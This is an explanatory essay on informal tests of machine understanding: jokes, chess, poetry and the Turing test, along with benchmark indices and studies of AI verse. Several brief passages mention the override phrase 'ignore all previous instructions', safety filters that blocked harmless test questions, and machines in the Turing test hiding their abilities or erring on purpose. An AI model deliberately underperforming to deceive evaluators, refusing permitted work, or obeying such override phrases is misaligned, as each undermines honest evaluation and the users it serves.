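# Jokes, emotions and conversation as tests of machine understanding, and how well they tracked what AI could do

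## What a folk test is and how to judge one

People have long judged machines by informal tests of whether a computer can hold a conversation, get a joke, read a feeling or show common sense. Film and television did much to spread the idea behind these tests, that a thinking machine is quick and exact at logic and arithmetic but bad at humour and emotion. The best-known example is Data, the android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), who calculates faster than anyone else aboard his ship but has no feelings and cannot tell a joke. In one early episode he takes lessons from a simulated comedian, with little success.

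The film *Short Circuit* (1986) turned the same picture into a test. Lightning strikes a military robot, Number 5, which escapes and insists that it is alive. Newton Crosby, the engineer who built it, suspects a malfunction, so he tells it a joke, hoping for a "spontaneous human response" (quoted in TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling). The robot laughs, which convinces him. Number 5 also reprograms three other robots sent to capture it, as RetroZap's *Short Circuit (1986)* recounts. An engineer worried about what the machine could do might have given that more weight than the laugh.

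The intuition also appears outside fiction. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Teaching Robots to Laugh* is subtitled "Expressing humor is a key part of being human". Its main example is Nao, a small android that slaps its knees and shakes its head when it laughs but doesn't understand jokes. In a study presented in 2015, Nao correctly identified up to 65% of people's happy laughter.

A folk test, such as Crosby's joke, is an informal task, based on everyday ideas about minds, that people use to judge whether a machine understands. The term "marker" is broader and covers any observable achievement that someone takes as evidence about a wider or later capability. A high score on a chemistry exam can be a marker without being a folk test. Folk tests rarely have a scoring rule, an agreed judge or a pass mark, which is one reason arguments over whether a machine has passed can go on for years.

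### What a pass might mean

People who propose a folk test may be making any of three claims, and they seldom say which. They may mean that if a machine passes, it understands in something like the way a person does. They may mean that a machine that passes will also be good at many other things. Or they may mean that larger changes are near, such as machines taking over most office work or becoming dangerous.

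Performance alone has not settled whether machines understand. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the dispute in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network which predicts text accurately is learning a model of the world and of people's hopes and motivations. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, had written with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Both sides could see that the machines were fluent but disagreed about what that fluency showed, so another fluent answer was unlikely to change either side's mind.

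General capability is easier to check, because anyone can give the machine other tasks. People infer many skills from one because of their experience with other people. Someone who follows a subtle joke can usually also follow directions and notice when a plan makes no sense. Mitchell argues that this pattern is much weaker in AI systems, whose abilities are "jagged", meaning that they are excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on others that a human would consider similar.

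The claim about larger changes concerns dates, so we can test it only by waiting. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the field, was already sceptical in 2017. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the public saw the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, as a kind of Rubicon. He thought a machine could pass the test for the wrong reasons, and he doubted that programming computers to make wisecracks would bring true AI any closer.

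Either of these claims can be true without the other. A machine might fail every philosopher's standard of understanding and still do an engineer's job, or it might judge comedy well and have little effect on the world. Arguments about whether a machine "really" gets a joke therefore provide hardly any evidence about what AI can do or how soon it will be powerful or dangerous.

### How the machines work and how people test them

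Most of the systems that have passed folk tests in recent years are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, trained to predict text. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text with the next word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", to use Mitchell's example, a trained model should give "deserved" a much higher probability than "grapes". Developers repeat this process over enormous numbers of web pages, books and transcripts. They usually then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, with much of this later training based on people's choices between alternative answers.

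Researchers compare models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One popular benchmark, GSM8K, consists of more than eight thousand school arithmetic word problems. A benchmark's value depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Mitchell gives the example of a network, described in 2018, that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It had partly learned to look for rulers, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, have a similar weakness when a machine takes them, because they are meant for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet.

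Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The Yale Review essay treats this as a strong sign that the earlier problems were in the training data.

Poor elicitation can distort results the other way. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort a tester uses to get a model's best performance, and testers who skimp on it will underrate the model. Even professionals differ over how to run a test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety filters blocked some harmless test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how some evaluators tried to measure the model alone, while others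 counted its refusals or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in its place. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded that the older model was used on roughly 8% of tasks. Folk tests are prone to both distortions. Someone who types a famous riddle into a chatbot may be testing its memory, and asking a free model one careless question reveals little about the best model available.

### Questions to put to a test

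To judge a folk test in hindsight, we need to know when a machine passed it, by whose standard, and when people had expected that to happen. If a machine passed decades before or after the expected date, or if machines passed several tests in an order nobody foresaw, then people had misjudged what the tests demanded. We need predictions written down beforehand, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

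It also matters what else the systems that passed could do at the time. If a machine passed but could do almost nothing else, that is evidence that the task had a narrow solution. A machine that had been doing much harder things for years before it passed is also evidence of this, in a different way. If the test was a good marker, the capabilities people associated with it should have followed after a system passed, and sooner than they would have otherwise.

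A likelihood ratio puts a number on predictive value. It is how much more probable a sign is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and it tells a person how far to shift their belief on seeing the sign:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign if true})}{P(\text{sign if false})}$$

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that machines will do most office work within ten years, and takes a machine that can explain new jokes as the sign. Suppose also that the sign would have appeared by now with probability 90% if the hypothesis is true and 60% if it is false. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the hypothesis is true in 100, and 90 of those show the sign. It is false in the other 900, and 540 of those show the sign. Seeing the sign leaves 630 possible worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 90 of them, so belief rises from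 10% to about 14%. If the 60% were 10% instead, only 90 of the 900 worlds where the hypothesis is false would show the sign. The hypothesis would then be true in 90 of the 180 remaining worlds, and belief would rise to 50%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second.

The two cases differed only in the chance of seeing the sign when the hypothesis is false, which people proposing folk tests tend not to estimate. Crosby had an idea of how a living robot would react to a joke, but he did not ask how often a lifeless one might laugh. Judging by Nao, that depends mostly on whether somebody has programmed it to laugh.

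The same arithmetic gives a less obvious result for failures. With the first set of numbers, the sign is absent in 370 worlds and the hypothesis is true in only 10 of them, so not seeing the sign cuts belief from 10% to under 3%. People could therefore have been right to take a machine's failure with jokes as evidence that it was limited, but wrong to expect that later success with jokes would be strong evidence that it no longer was.

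The ratio also depends on both the sign and the hypothesis. Explaining new jokes might be strong evidence that a machine handles language well, but almost no evidence about whether it can do office work.

### A yardstick for general capability

A common measure makes it easier to find out what else a system could do. By 2017, Marcus and his colleagues had concluded that no single test would be enough, just as no single event can measure athletic ability. Murray Campbell, an IBM researcher who had worked on the chess computer Deep Blue, favoured an "I-Athlon", a battery of automated tests that would yield one overall score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts roughly that idea into practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

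A plain average of benchmark scores would not do, because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model scores near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a method from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a statistical model estimates three quantities together: the capability *C* of each AI model, the difficulty *D* of each benchmark, and a slope *α* for how sharply scores on that benchmark climb as capability rises. The expected score is

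$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same rise takes it from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI separates models near its own level better, but it also runs out sooner. By the formula, a model at 174 should score above 99% on it and about 91% on WeirdML.

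Models tested on different sets of benchmarks can be placed on one scale if the sets overlap. If one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the same medium benchmark and a hard one, the shared benchmark links all the results. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The estimate uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

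In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models without that training, the rate was 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's guide to the ECI, 5 points corresponded at the index's launch to roughly a doubling of the length of software task that AI could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that relation still held, the current rate would mean nearly three doublings a year.

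Claude Fable 5.2 holds the latest record, 174, which Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of November 11, 2026. On the September trend line, the expected score for that week was 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of that range. Some of the jump may come from changes in the scale, because Epoch AI refits every score as new results arrive. The newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra's previous record as 169, but Lee had put it at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

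A single score can also hide a lot. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where an older rival beat it. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single ordering from easy to hard fits both. The index can rank machines against one another with some confidence, but placing humans on the same scale is much more doubtful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that, as with IQ, the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, so ten points near the top need not be the same amount of ability as ten points near the bottom.

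A high index also does not guarantee useful work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing before release and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

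The index can't be used to rate older machines, because Epoch AI gives a value only to models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Even a very strong chess program doesn't qualify, because it can't be run on the other benchmarks.

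## Playing chess and writing poetry

Many of the founders of AI research thought that the principles behind great chess lay behind all intelligent behaviour, so a researcher who found them in chess could apply them anywhere. They did not expect a machine to play world-class chess and be useless at everything else. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes a 1983 history of the field, according to which the founders believed that anyone who grasped the essence of great chess would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". According to the same history, they overlooked the fact that some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

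Herbert Simon, one of those founders, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Muehlhauser dates the peak of this optimism to 1956–1973 but finds that later writers exaggerate it. People often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they leave out the passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine within eight years that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky said the reporter had made it up. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within twenty years and 42% thought they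 were more than fifty years away.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tied chess to general intelligence even more tightly. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and music, he wrote that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, "but they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be "programs of general intelligence", and "just as temperamental as people". Asked to play, such a program might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

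Hofstadter thought that real intelligence requires the ability to step back from a task and see it as a whole, which he called "jumping out of the system". He thought a program that could beat everyone at chess would need this ability, and that nobody could confine a program with it to chess. He presented this as speculation and said that his opinions might change. If he had been right, a champion chess program would have been very strong evidence of general intelligence, because a machine without general intelligence would almost never play that well.

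### How Deep Blue won

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played two matches against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won the first, in February 1996, by 4 to 2 (Horgan, 1996, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). An improved Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. In *Brave New Chess World*, Chabris calls this Kasparov's first match defeat.

The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) describes how Deep Blue considered each legal move, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply, for six or more steps. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of every line. The program then worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the branch with the highest score and Kasparov the one with the lowest, and played the move with the best result under that assumption.

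The difficulty is the number of positions. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead (three by each side) means scoring 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Time reported that Deep Blue had 512 processors and reviewed 200 million positions a second, so this would take about nine seconds. Looking twelve half-moves ahead would take more than 500 years. Chess programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move once one reply refutes it, without examining the other replies. In the best case, pruning cuts the number of positions to about twice the square root of the total, so looking twelve half-moves ahead takes under twenty seconds.

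Deep Blue's speed came from chips that Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, built only for chess. Its evaluation function combined thousands of features of a position, such as king safety and pawn arrangement, and the team set most of the features' weights by hand. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster, played against the machine for months so that the engineers could find and fix its weaknesses.

None of those parts was any use for another task. A weight for pawn structure has no meaning in medicine, or even in draughts. Search does work in other games, but only where a program knows the exact rules, can try out moves with very little computation and can score the results. Ernest Davis observed in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which he wrote after the 1996 match, that Deep Blue could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". It could not answer elementary questions even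 about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In a New York Times report of February 1996, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he added, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The computer had lost the match, but its win in the opening game and a decade of progress in computer chess had convinced him.

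Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, had told his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. After the rematch, his *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) used the same comparison with flight to argue almost the opposite. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He agreed that the machine was not intelligent, but his reason was that it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the popular argument that its search was "blind". He argued that any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the firing of single neurons in a grandmaster's brain would look just as blind.

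McDermott's argument is the better guide to judging a machine. Someone who dismisses an ability whenever the process behind it looks mechanical will dismiss every ability a computer can have. It is fairer to judge a machine by the breadth of its abilities, and Deep Blue could only play chess.

In 1997, people who had linked chess to general intelligence concluded that chess needed less of it than they had thought, not that general intelligence had arrived. They were right, but they could have asked earlier how well a machine without general intelligence might play. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that early successes are selected for being easy applies here. Simon admitted in 1996 that he had expected progress to come from choosing which moves to examine, as people do, rather than from brute force. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested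 playing Go or preparing a tax return that didn't provoke an audit. Hofstadter's candidates were music, poetry and literature, and he said he would find it terrible if a computer created them at an artistic level.

### Sonnets and the feelings behind them

Poetry was already an old test by then. The British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson proposed it in a 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it.

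A machine could write any number of fine sonnets and still fail Jefferson's test, because the test depends on what caused the words. Alan Turing objected to this in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He argued that, taken strictly, Jefferson's standard means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, none of us could be sure that other people think, though in practice we assume they do.

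Turing suggested an oral examination instead. An examiner might ask a poet whose sonnet begins with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet might answer that it wouldn't scan. Turing thought that if the machine kept giving sensible answers like this, Jefferson would not dismiss it as a simple trick. Today's language models can easily hold such a conversation, although a famous sonnet is a poor choice of subject because it appears in their training data.

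In most later experiments, researchers have used a weaker test than either man proposed. They show readers a finished poem and ask who wrote it or how good it is. They don't question the author, and the readers' answers can't show whether the author felt anything.

### What readers made of machine verse

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, two philosophers of science, reported the best-known of these experiments in 2024. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American writer Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five poems for each poet, good or bad. Then 1,634 people each read five real poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and tried to tell them apart. Their answers were right 46.6% of the time. The Decoder's *People prefer AI poetry to Shakespeare when they don't know it's AI* gives the same figure.

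That is slightly worse than chance, and over 16,340 judgments the gap is too large to be bad luck. The readers were therefore relying on something in the poems that misled them. In a further experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty, originality and rhythm, and gave the machine's poems higher ratings.

Porter and Machery attribute the result to the simplicity of the machine's poems. They suspect, according to The Star's *ChatGPT writes better poetry than Shakespeare, most people think* (2024), that readers mistook difficult lines by human poets for nonsense generated by an AI. Porter points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* that Emily Dickinson sometimes breaks her rhyme scheme on purpose, which the imitations of her never did. About 90% of the readers read poetry a few times a year at most, so they had little experience to correct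 the mistake.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) found hardly an original thought or phrase in the fifty imitations. He also found that a simple rule correctly classifies about 88% of both the human and the machine poems. The rule labels a poem as the machine's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB, and as human otherwise. One "imitation" of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, which the model had reproduced from memory, so readers who correctly attributed it to Chaucer were marked wrong.

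Davis's rule shows that anyone who knew what to look for could easily tell the poems apart. Davis thinks participants would probably have scored very highly if they had first seen five examples of each kind. The experiment measured what readers in 2024 believed about machine verse at least as much as what the machine could write. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best verse AI could produce.

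Readers are also more likely to think a person wrote a poem if they rate it highly. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed data from the 230 people in Porter and Machery's rating experiment who were not told who wrote the poems and had to guess after rating each one. For every extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. The link was about as strong for the machine's poems as for the human ones. Readers may enjoy a poem more because they think a person wrote it, or may decide that a person wrote it because they enjoyed it. If the second is common, a machine that learns to please readers will pass for human without changing in any other way.

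One obvious objection is that better readers would do better. In Porter and Machery's own data, participants with more experience of poetry did not score measurably higher, but few of them had much. Three studies from 2026 used readers with more training:

| Study | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tohar and colleagues | 50 humanities students and graduates, Hebrew poems | Called 54% of human poems and 52% of AI poems human |
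| *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* | 16 people with knowledge of English poetry | Recognised about 45% of AI poems and 42.5% of human ones |
| *Who Wrote This Line?* | 4 people with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese literature | Scored 39 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy |

In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) put GPT-4 through a seven-month poetry workshop, teaching it a principle, criticising its drafts and asking for revisions. The model learned to write convincing free verse in Hebrew, and a commercial publisher brought out a book of it. But the researchers could not teach it to keep to classical rhyme and metre. GPT-4 therefore struggled with scansion, which Turing's imaginary poet got right and which most people would think of as the mechanical part of poetry.

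The other two results come from smaller panels. The 16 readers in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) saw three AI poems for every human one, though they may have expected an even split. The four readers in *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) judged 600 poems each, and some automatic detectors did better. None of these groups consisted of leading poets or critics, so the best human readers might still be able to tell the difference, but an ordinary literary education no longer seems to be enough.

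Experts may do better when asked to judge quality. Dataconomy's *Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets* (2024) describes work at the Spanish university UNED with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron, in which critics judged stories rather than poems and clearly preferred the human author's. Julio Gonzalo, one of the researchers, called the difference between critics and casual readers "immense". But a critic can think a text mediocre and still be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it.

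The strongest evidence against poetry as a test of machine understanding comes from older experiments. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech verse, reviews several of them. In one, which lacked proper controls, about 65% of readers could not identify the author when some of the poems came from rule-based programs such as RACTER. In 2017, Hopkins and Kiela used a small neural network of an older type, and readers judged 53.8% of its poems to be human-written. In 2018, crowdworkers trying to tell poems by a system called Deep-speare from human ones were right 53% of the time, close to chance. An expert who assessed the same poems preferred the machine's for rhyme and metre and the human ones for emotion and readability.

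These programs could do almost nothing except write verse, while GPT-4 could also write computer code and pass professional exams. Yet they all fooled readers about as often, so fooling readers with a poem is almost no evidence of general capability.

### Chess first, then verse, then bad chess

Adrienne Rich's poem "Artificial Intelligence" (1961), which the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes, correctly imagined computers winning at chess before writing poetry. Her speaker loses to a computer at chess and then imagines it writing poems "later on", after people have "force-fed" it on editions of everything humans have written. This process resembles pre-training, although Rich wrote the poem when no program could play a decent game of chess.

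Simon had expected machines to master chess and compose admirable music within the same decade. Hofstadter had expected one machine to both play chess and talk about poetry. Instead, Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. More than twenty years later, general-purpose language models wrote passable verse but played chess poorly. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, remarked that Deep Blue could not even play checkers. He added that AI systems could by 2022 switch between poetry and chess, yet still looked more like a clever trick than real intelligence. He thought that "basically nobody predicted this".

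A language model's weakness at chess follows from how it works. Deep Blue's chips generated only legal moves, whereas a language model usually receives the game as a list of moves in text and predicts the next one, so it has to infer where the pieces stand. The common openings appear many times in its training data, but after twenty moves the position is often new, and the model can lose track of a piece. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher had several OpenAI models play hundreds of games against chess programs. The best, a version of GPT-3.5, played at a rating of about 1750, the level of a good club player, yet it made illegal moves in 16% of its games. The versions that OpenAI had trained for conversation did worse.

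By August 2025 the best models were more reliable. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, held a knockout tournament in which eight general-purpose models played without help from chess programs. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to name a legal move. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, lost all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 this way. o3 then won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, which made beginners' mistakes such as giving away its queen.

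Those results are a minimum for what models can do now, after more than a year of rapid progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models also no longer need to be good at chess to play it well. An agent that can run programs can install Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than Deep Blue or any human player, and play its moves.

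## Holding a conversation

A conversation looks like a fairer test than a chess match or a poem, because the examiner can change the subject. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample examination moves from a sonnet to a sum to a chess problem.

### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

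Turing started from a party game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and has to say which one is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

The pass mark therefore depends on how often interrogators go wrong when both players are human. If they go wrong in 40% of games between a man and a woman, they must go wrong in at least 40% of the machine's games for it to pass. Most researchers now use a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both claim to be the human. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will be right half the time, so the machine passes if interrogators choose it as the human in about 50% of games or more.

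Turing treated passing the test as evidence that a machine could think, but he accepted that a machine might fail because it thought in a way very unlike ours. The test also rewards a machine for hiding its strengths. Turing remarked that fast, perfect arithmetic would give a machine away, just as slow, inaccurate arithmetic would expose a man pretending to be one. In his sample examination, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by a hundred, perhaps on purpose.

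Turing's forecast is separate from his standard for passing the test, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A machine that fooled three interrogators in ten would fulfil this forecast and still fail the test. Turing was much more cautious about a real pass, saying in 1952 that it would take "at least 100 years", according to Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*.

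Turing was roughly right about the hardware. He assumed a storage capacity of a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary home computers had that much by 2000, but nobody yet knew how to write the program.

### Early chatbots and the people who judged them

ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, needed hardly any storage. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and applied a rule attached to each one (Weizenbaum, 1966). In one of Weizenbaum's examples, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, the program could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can answer almost any remark with a question and so needs little knowledge of the world.

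Joseph Weizenbaum invited students and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to try ELIZA, and many confided in it. According to IEEE Spectrum, their sense of intimacy persisted after he explained how the program worked and that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Korducki quotes his later conclusion that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People now call projecting human qualities onto a program the ELIZA effect.

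These users knew that ELIZA was a program and confided in it anyway. A program can therefore win people's trust long before it can pass as a person. The ELIZA effect is a different weakness from the one that matters in Turing's game, where the interrogator is suspicious from the start and wants to catch the machine.

PARRY, a 1972 chatbot that imitated a patient with paranoia, was put through something closer to a real test. Physicians who read transcripts had trouble telling whether the patient was a person or a program. The choice of character helped, because a paranoid patient may well take offence or refuse to answer, so a strange reply did not reveal that PARRY was a program.

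From 1991 the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, paid a few thousand dollars for the most humanlike entry. Temtsin and colleagues recount that its early rules restricted each conversation to a single topic, which the contestant chose. Examiners therefore could not change the subject, which is the main advantage of conversation over chess as a test. The organisers later offered $25,000 to any program that convinced half the jury that it was human, and nobody won it. They also made the $100,000 grand prize harder to win, partly because some chatbots were getting better at the contest without showing any capacity for thought. The last contest was in 2019.

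In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because a third of the judges at its contest had taken it for a person. The organisers had used Turing's forecast as the pass mark. Goostman's developers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to forgive its bad English and ignorance. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus recalls asking it whether it read The New Yorker. It replied that it read so many books it couldn't remember which ones. He also quotes a post-mortem of its 2012 performance, which lists its methods as changing the subject, asking questions and occasionally adding humour.

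Goostman was as narrow as Deep Blue. It could only deflect questions in character, and Marcus is right that AI research gained nothing lasting from it. If we count the Reading contest, Turing's forecast came true fourteen years late, mostly because the developers had chosen a persona that plausibly excused bad answers.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

Language models first did well at an easier version of the test, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human, with no second witness for comparison. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. Players recognised the models only 60% of the time. In a similar experiment in 2024, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games and real people to be human in only 67%. In three-person games, interrogators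 had caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen reported the first clear pass in the three-person game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They released a preprint in 2025, and PNAS published a longer version in May 2026. They recruited 284 people, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The median conversation was eight messages long, so interrogators typically judged each witness on about four replies.

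Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also told some to adopt a "persona", that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. The first three columns cover 1,023 five-minute games, and the last covers 396 fifteen-minute games from a later experiment.

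| Witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

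A score of 50% could mean that the interrogators weren't trying, since people who click at random choose the machine half the time, however bad it is. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. If the interrogators had all been guessing, ELIZA would also have scored about 50%. It scored 23%, so most of them could tell a person from a weak program. Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% either, because it pulls every score towards 50%. The interrogators had definite ideas about how a person writes, and GPT-4.5, playing a character, fitted those ideas better than the real people did.

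The ELIZA control can show only that the interrogators were paying attention, not that they knew what to look for in a modern language model. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was so unlike the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Online interrogators were right about ELIZA only 73% of the time, so the 1966 program fooled them 27% of the time, within three points of the 30% Turing had forecast for 2000.

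### What the interrogators asked

The interrogators' questions show what people in the 2020s thought would be hard for a machine. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job. In 50% they asked about social and emotional matters, such as opinions, feelings, humour and personal experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions did.

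Questions about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that training data contain so many descriptions of being in love, or of wind on the face, that a model can easily write another. Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its role. Few people tried either method, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

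The interrogators mostly explained their verdicts by mentioning the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they noticed how directly a witness answered questions, or that it lacked some piece of knowledge. One interrogator wrote that the witnesses "didn't know something that any AI should know". Machines in Turing's day were held back by having too little knowledge, but a language model has to appear less knowledgeable than it is to pass as human.

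### Longer games, other languages and speech

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with an older model in the same year that Jones and Bergen released their preprint. They followed Turing's instructions more closely than anyone before them, running 37 games between a man and a woman and 37 between a person and GPT-4-Turbo, with no time limit. Interrogators identified the man in only 16 games but the machine in 36. The researchers wrote that they did "not dare to estimate how long it will take" before a chatbot had any chance of passing.

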